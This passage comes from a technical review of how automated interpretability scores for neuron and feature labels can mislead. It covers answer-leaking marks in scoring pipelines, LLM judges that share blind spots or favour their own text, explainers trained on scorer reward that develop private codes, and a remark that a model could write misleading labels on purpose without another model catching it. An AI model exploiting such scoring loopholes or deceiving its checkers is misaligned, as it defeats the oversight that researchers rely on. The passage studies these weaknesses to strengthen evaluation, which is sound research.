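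So the labels carried information about their features, though they could still have been wrong or incomplete. For example, the label "Socrates" would easily beat a random label on a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applies a finer test by damaging the right label instead of replacing it. One version randomly drops half of the cases that count as examples of the concept, and another adds cases that don't belong. A sound measure should give a lower score in both versions. Recall, the share of active cases that a label covers, fails the second version because a label that covers too much still covers every active case.

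A random label can also fit by accident. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines collisions, where one label describes many features equally well. Its data cover only 722 human-labelled features. It predicts that machine-written labels collide more often, but doesn't measure this. When labels collide, a shuffled label scores better than it should, which makes the real label's advantage look too small.

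Shuffling can also make the label look more important than it is, because a wrong label misleads the scorer as well as removing the right label's help. Given the label "Norse gods" and passages about tax law, a scorer will probably reject every passage, even if the marks give the answers away. The score then falls to 0.5, so the test doesn't show that the marks alone could have earned a higher score.

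A rule that doesn't use the label finds those clues directly. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if it beats the best label-free rule and falls to that rule's level or lower when the label is shuffled. Both comparisons need to use the same test passages, because van der Ben and colleagues found that scores change a lot from one draw to the next. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) uses a different control, running the loop on an untrained network, which tests the features rather than the labels.

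### A mark on the ninth token

In a single-author preprint from October 2026, Chen searched the test data of four public pipelines for label-free rules. The largest set comes from Neuronpedia, which stores old fuzzing runs. Chen drew 500 random features from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. These features had 1,001 stored runs in total, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B did all but one of them.

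Each run has 20 active passages and five inactive ones. Neuronpedia cuts the active passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which put the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of the active passages in the sample. The pipeline then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum, so the ninth token almost always has a mark.

An inactive passage has no active tokens to mark, so the software picks positions at random. But it resets its random number generator to the same starting value each time, so it marks the same positions in every inactive passage of a run, and these almost never include the ninth position.

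A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which read the label and the text, averaged 0.838 on the same runs (0.864 for Gemini and 0.812 for Llama).

The 0.979 figure depends on a reconstruction of which tokens were marked, because Neuronpedia stored the passages, the activations and the scorers' answers but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. If that version is wrong, the marks on the inactive passages could be in different places, so Chen also calculated the result with those marks placed at random. The rule then scored 0.880. Inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average, so random placement puts one on the ninth of 17 tokens about 21% of the time. The rule should therefore be right on about 79% of the inactive passages and nearly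 all the active ones, which gives about the same score. At 0.880 the rule still has a higher average than the language models, but it beats them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

Another rule only counts the marks in a passage, and it scores 0.969. It works because inactive passages have more marks than active ones, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9. The software marks only the stronger active tokens in active passages, but it gives inactive passages as many marks as the active passages have active tokens on average, rounded up.

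### The clue changes between pipelines

Removing one clue from the passages can leave another. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages in which the peak can fall anywhere. On these, the centre rule scores only 0.552, but the counting rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. These scores come from only 27 runs on 12 features.

Current versions of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, no longer centre the passages by default. But delphi always marks position 24, counting from zero, in a 32-token inactive passage. Only 4.3% of active passages have a mark there, so the rule "active unless position 24 has a mark" scores 0.978. Chen found that delphi also reuses one random seed when it picks passages, so the explainer has already read ten of each feature's 50 active test passages.

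A formula gives the most that any rule of this kind can score. Let $p_+(k)$ be the share of active passages with $k$ marks and $p_-(k)$ the share of inactive ones. The best possible balanced accuracy from counting marks is

$$\mathrm{BA}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_+(k) - p_-(k)|\right).$$

Suppose every inactive passage has four marks and only 5% of active passages do. The absolute differences between the two distributions of mark counts then sum to 1.9, and the best rule based on mark count scores 0.975. If the pipeline gave each inactive passage the marks of a randomly chosen active one, the distributions would match and no such rule could beat 0.5. The same is true of rules based on the positions of the marks. Chen derived this fix but did not build or score any passages with it.

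Detection passages have no marks for a judge to exploit, but the scoring can still reward a judge that ignores the label. *SAEBench* tests each latent on ten random passages and four chosen for their activation, and reports plain accuracy. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" gets 10 of 14 right, an accuracy of 0.71.

Kim and colleagues take their activating examples from Neuronpedia and, like EleutherAI in 2024, put the wrong marks on inactive tokens in those passages. If the passages were centred on the peak, the ninth token would be marked only in the correct cases, and the centre rule would be almost perfect. Chen did not examine Kim and colleagues' test data, so it isn't clear whether this affects the scores they report.

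### Why a correlation rewards finding the right passages

The top-and-random simulation scores that Bills and colleagues reported pool the tokens of every passage into one correlation. A prediction can therefore earn credit for telling active passages from inactive ones, even if it is useless for predicting activations within each passage.

Suppose a test has ten passages of ten tokens. In five of them, the feature has an activation of 10 on three tokens. Every other value is 0. Now predict 1 on every token of those five passages and 0 on every token of the others. The recorded values add up to 150, the predicted ones to 50 and their products to 150, so

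$$r = \frac{150 - (150 \times 50)/100}{\sqrt{1275 \times 25}} \approx 0.42.$$

The prediction gets this score because the formula compares each token with 1.5, the average over the whole test. Tokens average 3 in the active passages and 0 in the others, so a prediction that is high for the first group and low for the second is right on average. It would get no credit from a correlation calculated within one passage, because the prediction is the same for every token in the passage.

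Chen uses a standard identity to separate the two kinds of credit:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{B\hat B}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between predicted and recorded activations after subtracting each passage's average from both, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the predicted and recorded passage averages. $B$ is the share of the variation in recorded activations that comes from differences between passages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. A prediction that is constant within every passage can score at most $\sqrt{B}$. Chen writes this bound as $\eta$, and in the example it is also 0.42.

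OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five top-activating passages first. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted 1 on every token of the first five passages and 0 on the rest. This rule scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons. Chen devised the rule after looking at the data, so it is a less convincing test than one chosen in advance. GPT-4 also wasn't given the order of the passages, so it can't have used it. But the average of $\eta$ on these neurons is 0.288, so someone who knew only each passage's average activation would have outscored GPT-4 by a wide margin.

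A scorer that uses the label to find the right passages deserves credit, because that is the task in detection. But the pooled score doesn't show whether the scorer also found the right tokens, which matters when researchers compare scorers. Chen's main scorer is Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. On the 400 neurons, Jev averaged 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages and only 0.010 from differences within them. The lead disappeared when Chen compared the rank order of the tokens instead of their values.

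### Passages cut at random points

Chen also built test passages without the position clue. An early attempt joined four stored snippets into one passage, but that only moved the peaks to the centre of each snippet. A rule that predicted activity at those centres scored 0.496, and Jev scored 0.476.

The version that worked used 64-token passages of ordinary web text. For each of 49 features, Chen cut five passages around active tokens, with the peak activation at a random position, and added five random passages. Predicting activity on the centre token now scored 0.003. Even predicting it at the best single position, chosen with the answers known, scored 0.015.

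| Prediction | Average simulation score on 49 features |
|---|---|
| Jev with the real label | 0.331 |
| Jev with a shuffled label | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the real label | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a shuffled label | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen with the answers known | 0.171 |
| Each passage's true average activation ($\eta$) | 0.166 |

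This is good evidence that Jev was using the labels. It beat the shuffled version on 46 of the 49 features, and 0.285 of its 0.331 came from within passages, where knowing which passages are active doesn't help. Llama also did much better with the real labels, but its results couldn't be distinguished from those of a rule given the best position for each feature.

Anyone building such passages has to reproduce the original activations, which is easy to get wrong. When Chen ran the stored snippets through GPT-2 without the special token that normally opens a text, the median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.082, compared with 0.978 when the token was included. Without the token, the first real word gets a huge activation vector and accounts for most of what the autoencoder records.

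### Whether the clues distort the scores

Even if a rule outscores the language models, the models may not be following it. In the stored runs for 50 features, Chen found 16 passages for each of three scorers where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Eleven were active passages without a mark in the centre, and the scorers correctly accepted nine, nine and ten of them. The other five were inactive passages with a mark in the centre, and all three scorers rejected every one. So the models rarely followed the rule in these passages, although 16 is a very small sample.

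It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks. They did better on features where the counting rule also did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They may have responded to the number of marks, or the scorers and the rule may both do well on features that are active on only a few obvious tokens.

Chen also tested whether the position clue changes which features look best explained, using criteria fixed before the analysis. Jev scored 49 features on the stored snippets and on the cleaner, randomly cut passages. If the clue drove the ranking, Jev's scores on the stored snippets should correlate more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's scores on the randomly cut passages. The rank correlation was 0.51 with the centre rule's scores and 0.73 with Jev's scores on the randomly cut passages, so the test did not show that the clue reorders features.

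The test could have missed a moderate effect. Chen tried the same criteria on invented scores that mixed the two influences, and the criteria reliably detected a problem only when the centre rule had at least 70% of the weight. The result also comes from one scorer and one autoencoder.

The position clue is more likely to affect the size of a score than the order of the features. Jev averaged 0.478 on the stored snippets and 0.331 on the randomly cut passages, and scored lower on the randomly cut passages for 44 of the 49 features. The passages also differed in length and in the share of inactive text, so the position clue may account for only part of the drop. A researcher who compared two autoencoders using differently cut passages could mistake a gap like this for a difference in interpretability.

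The risk is greater for scorers trained on such data. Chen trained a small model on stored snippets for 360 features to predict which tokens are active, and it scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. Yet giving the model trained with labels shuffled ones cut its score to 31% of the original, because the wrong labels led to wrong predictions. Someone who ran only the shuffled-label control would have wrongly concluded that most of the score came from the labels.

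Chen declares no affiliation with TypeSafe AI and presents Jev as proof that a scorer can pass these controls, not as a recommendation. Jev's training data are secret and may include OpenAI's 2023 release, but the activations for the randomly cut passages were new. Because of the comparison with Llama, an open model, the main finding depends less on a product that nobody outside the company can inspect.

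### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Unlike Chen's rules, which ignore the words in a passage, a language model reads them and may answer from general knowledge instead of the explanation it was given. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this problem in a related test, where the scorer predicts a text classifier's output rather than a feature's activation.

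The classifiers sorted texts such as film reviews, news articles and short biographies into categories. In each trial, a language model acting as simulator read a description of the task and predicted the classifier's answers on 20 new texts. Some prompts also included 20 examples of the classifier's answers, and some added an explanation of how the classifier worked. The explanations were lists of concepts taken from the classifier's activations, scores for the influence of each word, or written reasons. Poché and colleagues chose the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them. A simulator that always gave the true category would therefore agree with the classifier half the time.

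The explanations made little difference. Concept explanations raised agreement by one to three percentage points for Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B and Phi-4, whose averages were mostly between 64% and 68%. Written reasons gave no reliable gain for any of the three. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with explanations than without. The simulators gave the same answer across different prompts 77% to 90% of the time, even when one of the prompts contained only the task description.

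On film reviews, the simulators classified the sentiment themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. With only the task description, every simulator matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate the classifier usually lowered its score.

Explanations of very different quality could also get the same score. To explain how a classifier recognised dentists, one method listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence in favour, and another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against. Both methods scored 0.712 on the set of biographies that included dentists.

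Hiding the category names makes the simulator predict "Class 0" or "Class 1", so it can't rely on what it knows about dentists. But an explanation can then score well by revealing the names, even if it contains nothing about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation, which only linked each hidden class to its real name, such as "surgeon". It scored 0.022 higher than the best genuine method and 0.138 higher than no explanation. When the real names were visible, it added only 0.002.

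Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation of this kind as a baseline and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong. They also advise researchers to choose new or difficult tasks, report results separately for several simulators, and give effect sizes along with statistical significance. Explanations helped more on a set of texts with easily confused emotions, where the simulators couldn't rely as much on general knowledge. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations. Poché and colleagues also accept that small gains don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations, which may have contained little useful information.

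Feature labels are less exposed to this shortcut. A language model can tell whether a review is positive without help, but it has no general knowledge of which passages activate latent 50817. Fuzzing may still allow a similar shortcut, though, because the scorer sees several passages at once. If the marks in four of them fall on "return", "returned", "back" and "retreat", and in the fifth on "the" and "of", a model could guess which one is wrong without reading the label. Chen's rules use only the marks and the order of the passages, so they can't detect a shortcut that depends on the words. One way to test for it would be to give the scorer the same passages with no label and ask which markings look wrong.

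## When the explainer and the scorer share the same biases

A scorer can read a wrong label carefully and still approve it because it misunderstands the feature in the same way the explainer does.

Suppose a feature is active on participles after "was", as in "was granted" and "was built". Most of the passages the explainer receives come from court reports, so it writes the label "legal rulings". Explainers may often favor topic labels like this one because topics are easier to spot than grammatical patterns. A scorer with the same bias, shown the same court reports and asked how well the label fits, will probably give it full marks.

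Detection is harder to pass this way, because a passage such as "The bridge was built in 1932" activates the feature but doesn't fit the label "legal rulings". The mistake goes unnoticed only if the test contains few such passages.

Detection scoring can also miss a shared mistake when the label is vague. Suppose a feature is active on financial losses and its label is "loss". The test has 100 active passages and 100 inactive ones, and 20 of the inactive ones are about bereavement. A scorer that takes "loss" to mean money, as the explainer did, scores 1.0. A scorer that also counts bereavement marks those 20 passages as active and scores (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The lower score better reflects how useful the label is to a human reader, who would probably also expect the feature to respond to bereavement.

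The overlap is greatest when one model both explains and scores. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads a feature's top-activating passages, then writes the description and gives the score in response to a single prompt. The researchers checked its annotations against human ones, which matters because recorded activations could not show the score to be wrong. Two models from one company often share training data and methods. Models from different companies still learn from much of the same public text, so using another company's scorer reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

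### How many wrong labels get through

Suppose an explainer labels 1,000 features and gets 300 of them wrong. The scorer passes 90% of the 700 correct labels, or 630. If the scorer's errors are independent of the explainer's, it might pass only 10% of the wrong labels. If it shares the explainer's biases, it might pass 60%.

| Scorer | Right labels passed | Wrong labels passed | Share of all labels passed | Wrong labels among those passed |
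|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared blind spot | 630 | 30 | 66% | 4.5% |
| Shared blind spot | 630 | 180 | 81% | 22% |

In general, if a share $w$ of labels are wrong, and the scorer passes a share $f$ of the wrong ones and $p$ of the right ones, the share of wrong labels among those that pass is

$$\frac{wf}{wf + (1-w)p}.$$

A researcher usually sees only the overall pass rate, which is higher when the scorer shares the explainer's biases. Unless the researcher has another way to find the wrong labels that the scorer passes, the worse pipeline will look better.

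### How many judges a panel is worth

An obvious remedy is to use several scorers and trust a label only if they agree. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If $n$ judges make errors of equal variance, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$, then averaging their answers reduces the variance as much as averaging this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

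The panel is equivalent to $n$ independent judges when $r = 0$ and to one when $r = 1$. For values of $r$ in between, it is equivalent to fewer than $1/r$ independent judges, however many are added.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured $r$ for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Over 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

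$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

judges. No number of similar judges could raise that above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members made independent errors. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas about 0.02% would be expected if their errors were independent.

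Picking a scorer from another company may help less than expected. In Kohli's data, pairs of models from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.603. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

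Some of this shared error arises because many of the sentences are ambiguous, and the "right" answer for those is only the most popular one. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Samples of ten human answers were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8, so the people made more varied mistakes than the models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *DECODE*, found similar overlap on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random choices. Some agreement above a third is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The overlap was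 greater between models from the same company. It was also greater between more accurate models, even from different companies, and researchers tend to want the most accurate models as explainers and scorers.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

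Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check product data for online shops, found that its panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges but still beat every individual judge. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, a wider gap than Kohli found.

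*RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, with the highest on a dataset where GPT-4 wrote the reference ratings. These appear to be correlations between the judges' scores, not their errors. Judges that are both right also give similar scores, so the figures probably overstate how often the judges are wrong on the same items.

How much a second scorer helps filter the 1,000 feature labels depends on the correlation between the two scorers' errors. Suppose each scorer passes 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones, and a label has to pass both. If their errors are independent, about 567 right labels and 3 wrong ones pass, so 0.5% of the passing labels are wrong. If they make exactly the same errors, 4.5% are wrong, the same as with a single scorer. With a correlation of 0.39, 2.2% are wrong, which is about half the rate with a single scorer but about four times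 the rate with independent errors.

### Leniency towards familiar text

Scorers may also overrate text they wrote themselves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over text by other models or people. The definition doesn't require the model to recognise the text as its own.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests that models favor their own text because it is usually predictable to them. The models it examined gave higher marks to text that they found more predictable. If that is right, models should also favor text by similar models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that they do. The more a model's answers resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. The link persisted after the researchers controlled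 for accuracy.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) concludes that much of the self-preference in capable models is legitimate, meaning the model's own answer is better. But judges sometimes preferred their own answer when it was worse, particularly on tasks they were bad at.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked whether even those cases have anything to do with authorship. They took questions that a judge had answered worse than a rival model and measured how strongly the judge still preferred its own answer. They then swapped in an equally bad answer from a third model. If $s_J$ is the probability that judge $J$ picks the worse answer, the part due to authorship is

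$$\Delta = s_J(\text{own bad answer}) - s_J(\text{another model's bad answer}).$$

If the judge picks the other model's bad answer just as often as its own, it can't tell good answers from bad ones on that question. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with 16 models and nine datasets and found that this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

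On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, the remaining preference grew with model size. Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no extra preference for their own bad answers. The excess was 4.9 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion one and 11.9 for the 32-billion one. Explainers and scorers are usually near the top of this range or larger.

Few of these studies involve models judging explanations. In one that does, *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025), models ranked explanations of why a text was or wasn't biased. Each model ranked its own explanations higher than other models ranked them. The comparison lacks a control like the one Roytburg and colleagues used, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to authorship.

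### Predicting activations instead of grading text

In *DECODE*, Kim and colleagues use Llama 3.1 70B both to write labels and to score them, and they acknowledge that this may introduce self-preference. They argue that their tests reduce this bias because the scorer classifies passages and doesn't judge the label's quality. They don't test this argument in the main text.

Detection tests are a good answer to self-preference because the scorer can't raise a label's score just by preferring it, as a judge can when it grades its own labels directly (for example, in *ScopeSAE*).

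The argument doesn't work against correlated error. Kohli measured shared mistakes on classification tasks, and Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models on multiple-choice questions. The scorer that takes "loss" to mean money interprets the word as the explainer did, without favouring anything.

The size of the effect is harder to estimate for feature labels. Judges on a panel all answer the same question, whereas an explainer produces a label from passages and a scorer makes predictions from a label, so an error correlation of 0.39 between judges can't simply be applied to an explainer and a scorer. Shared errors can also make good labels look bad. If every available scorer fails to recognize that "citation omitted" means something is missing, they will all give the correct label "missing" a low score.

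A model could also write misleading labels on purpose, and another model's approval wouldn't rule that out.

### Three explainers and one scorer

Kim and colleagues had no correct labels to compare against, so they looked for agreement instead. They collected three labels for each of 16,384 latents from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama scored all the labels by fuzzing and detection, and a text-embedding model supplied a third score. The idea comes from qualitative research, in which several people code the same interviews separately and researchers trust the codes on which the coders agree.

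The software splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each label has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. A group $k$ with phrases from $E_k$ of the $N$ explainers gets the score

$$S_k = \frac{E_k - 1}{N - 1} \sum_{j \in k} w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of phrase $j$. The latent's consensus score is the sum of its group scores divided by $N$. Suppose two explainers write "missing items" and the third writes "legal citations". The group for "missing items" gets (1/2) × 2 = 1, the other gets 0, and the consensus is 1/3. If all three wrote "missing items", it would be 1.

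A consensus of 1 could also mean that all three models made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that consensus may reflect shared biases, so they also check whether the three scores agree. But two of those scores come from Llama, which also wrote a third of the labels. The embedding score doesn't depend on Llama's judgement, but it tracked human ratings poorly in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. The real correlation between the three explainers' errors is unknown, but if it were 0.39, they would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent explainers.

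Three interpretability researchers then used the software to sort the latents into five categories. One was for latents with adequate labels, and another, "Noisy Activation", was for latents with no coherent pattern. Two were for latents whose labels missed a pattern, with one for surface patterns, such as a shared prefix, and one for contextual patterns, such as a topic. The last was for pairs of latents that split one concept arbitrarily. Each researcher spent about two hours sorting, and a classifier extended their decisions to the latents they hadn't inspected.

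Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 latents. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Who assigned the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Scores and fixed thresholds only | 0.36 |
| One expert | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
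| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Most of the gain in the table comes from replacing the classifier's guesses with human decisions, rather than from consensus among people. The experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 individually, while the classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contained only latents that at least one expert had inspected, so combining all three experts' decisions left no classifier guesses. Majority voting applied to only 33 latents and produced a net gain of nine correct answers, so the study is better evidence for having people read the passages than for majority voting.

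A rule based only on scores classed 58% of the noisy latents as well explained, which gives a rough idea of how many bad labels the scores let through. That is close to the 60% assumed for the scorer with a blind spot, but shared bias need not be the cause. The rule's cut-off was an average score of 0.35, on tests where guessing gives 0.5, so it was lenient with all latents.

The evidence that explainers overlook grammar and spelling more than topics is weak. In the reference set, the labels missed a surface pattern for 16 latents and a contextual one for 11, a difference too small to rely on. One of the experts said that they also found surface patterns easier to overlook, so a human reader may not correct such a bias.

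The human check wasn't fully independent of the models either. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors each labelled the reference set, and the author consulted the model's reasons before choosing the final categories. Kim and colleagues describe the result as one author's interpretation, not independent ground truth.

One expert also read the explainers' consensus before the passages. For latent 10361, the consensus was "missing". The expert searched for that idea, found few matches and marked the labels inadequate, but reversed the decision after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The same thing happened with two other latents. The consensus was right in all three cases, but reading it first had narrowed what the expert looked for. The two experts who studied the passages first had no such reversals, and Kim and colleagues recommend that software show the evidence before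 the consensus.

### Qwen and Mistral score each other's labels

Another way to limit self-preference is to make sure no model scores its own labels. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B. Each model wrote one-sentence labels, then used the other's labels to predict whether a latent was active in new passages.

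Delisle and Tan scored labels as a side test while studying a different problem, which is that a few entries in a model's activations can be so large that a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with ones trained after removing that direction. For each of eight subject models, they scored labels for the 100 latents whose removal most worsened the model's predictions. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, for both kinds of autoencoder on five of the eight models.

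| Subject model | Qwen writes, Mistral scores | Mistral writes, Qwen scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 → 0.727 | 0.665 → 0.715 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 → 0.732 | 0.669 → 0.743 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.521 → 0.722 | 0.586 → 0.699 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.835 → 0.742 | 0.831 → 0.733 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.800 → 0.760 | 0.789 → 0.751 |

Scores change in the same direction under both pairings for all eight subject models, although the change for Gemma 2 9B is within the margin of error. The size of the change differs between pairings. On GPT-2, the gain is 0.257 when Qwen writes the labels and 0.049 when Mistral does, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. Someone who had run only one pairing would have reported either a large improvement or a marginal one, depending on the pairing.

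On a harder test, in which the inactive passages activate a latent with a similar direction, whether the score improved sometimes depended on the pairing. For GPT-2, it rose from 0.411 to 0.633 with Qwen's labels and fell from 0.629 to 0.619 with Mistral's. The pattern was the same for Qwen 2.5 7B. The falls are small and are reported without margins of error, so they may only mean that there was no gain.

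It isn't clear why the pairings differ. Qwen may have written worse labels for the odd latents in the ordinary autoencoders, or Mistral may have used those labels less well. For 100 randomly chosen latents in the ordinary autoencoders, the order reversed, and Qwen's labels scored by Mistral did better on all eight subject models. Because neither model scored its own labels, self-preference can't explain the gains. A blind spot shared by Qwen and Mistral could still affect both columns, and Kohli's results suggest that models from different companies often share blind spots.

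### Comparing all four pairings

To find out whether a model gives its own labels an advantage, a researcher needs two models, A and B, in every combination of roles. Let $S_{AB}$ be the average score when A writes the labels and B scores them. The simplest assumption is that each score is a sum of four parts, which are a common baseline, the writer's skill, the scorer's skill, and a bonus $m$ when the two are the same model. The bonus is then

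$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{AA} + S_{BB} - S_{AB} - S_{BA}\right).$$

Suppose model A's labels score 0.82 when A grades them and 0.74 when model B does, while B's labels score 0.76 with A and 0.78 with B. The average bonus for a model grading its own labels is (0.82 + 0.78 − 0.74 − 0.76)/2 = 0.05. If the researcher had scored only A's labels, the difference between the two scorers would have been 0.08, because A is also the better scorer by 0.03 on average.

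Several studies have run some of the combinations:

| Study | Writes the labels | Scores them | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | A second scorer |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Llama 3.1 70B | A second scorer |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A second writer |
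| Delisle and Tan | Qwen2.5-32B, Mistral Small 24B | The other model | Models scoring their own labels |

None of the four studies allows a calculation of $m$, so they leave open whether a same-model bonus exists for feature labels, though a complete comparison may exist elsewhere. Paulo and colleagues found similar detection and fuzzing scores whether Llama or Claude did the scoring, so there is no sign of a large bonus for Llama. But Claude may be the better scorer, which could hide a bonus.

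The *DECODE* labels are also hard to compare because they were generated from different inputs. Llama's labels came from passages that Kim and colleagues sampled across the activation range, while the other two models' labels came from Neuronpedia. A fair test would give both explainers the same examples and both scorers the same test passages. In the pipeline that van der Ben and colleagues tested, the average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text collection, a much wider spread than a bonus of 0.05. The inactive passages should include near misses, such as passages about bereavement for the label "loss".

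A positive bonus wouldn't show that the scorer was approving wrong labels. A model may do better with its own wording because it understands that wording correctly. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could adapt the control from Roytburg and colleagues and give scorer A wrong labels written by A and equally wrong labels written by B for the same features. If A passed 60% of its own wrong labels and 10% of B's, that would be direct evidence of a shared blind spot, and both figures could be used in the formula for wrong labels that get through. Adding a third model from A's family would show whether related models share the problem.

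Scoring 1,000 features in all four pairings would cost about $24, at Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $588 per 100,000 features for detection. Finding out which labels are wrong would take more work, because neither A nor B can be used to decide. The researcher could build artificial features whose meaning is known in advance, or write new text that fits each label and see whether it activates the feature.

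## Explainers trained on the score: simulators as reward and natural language autoencoders

In the pipelines covered so far, the scorer grades the explainer's labels, but the grades don't change either model. Researchers can also use the grades to train the explainer. It then learns to write whatever the scorer rewards, including labels that score well for the wrong reasons.

Suppose a feature is active on capitalised words, and a scorer treats the phrase "specific terms" as a hint to predict activity on capitals. An untrained explainer might use that phrase occasionally, but one trained on the scores would learn to use it for every such feature. The scorer's predictions would be correct, but a person reading "specific terms" wouldn't think of capital letters. Training can therefore create the kind of private code that Oikarinen and Weng worried about, even between two separate models.

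### Keeping the best of 25 labels

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for Transluce, an independent research lab. GPT-4o mini wrote many candidate labels for each neuron from different selections of its top-activating passages. A simulator used each candidate to predict the neuron's activations on 20 other strongly activating passages and five random ones. The pipeline kept the label with the highest simulation score.

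Five candidate labels for one neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The lowest-scoring was a vague label about technical information or official documentation, and the highest was a list of word fragments that included "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". Writing several labels and keeping the one that scores highest can help.

Choi and colleagues then trained both the explainer and the simulator on the highest-scoring labels. They took the best of 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to write that label on the first attempt. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the simulator in two stages. The first version learned to predict recorded activations from randomly chosen candidate labels, and the second learned from the labels that the first had scored highest. For the published database, they kept the best of 25 labels from the trained explainer. The untrained explainer would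 have needed about 150 attempts to match the score that the trained one reached with 50.

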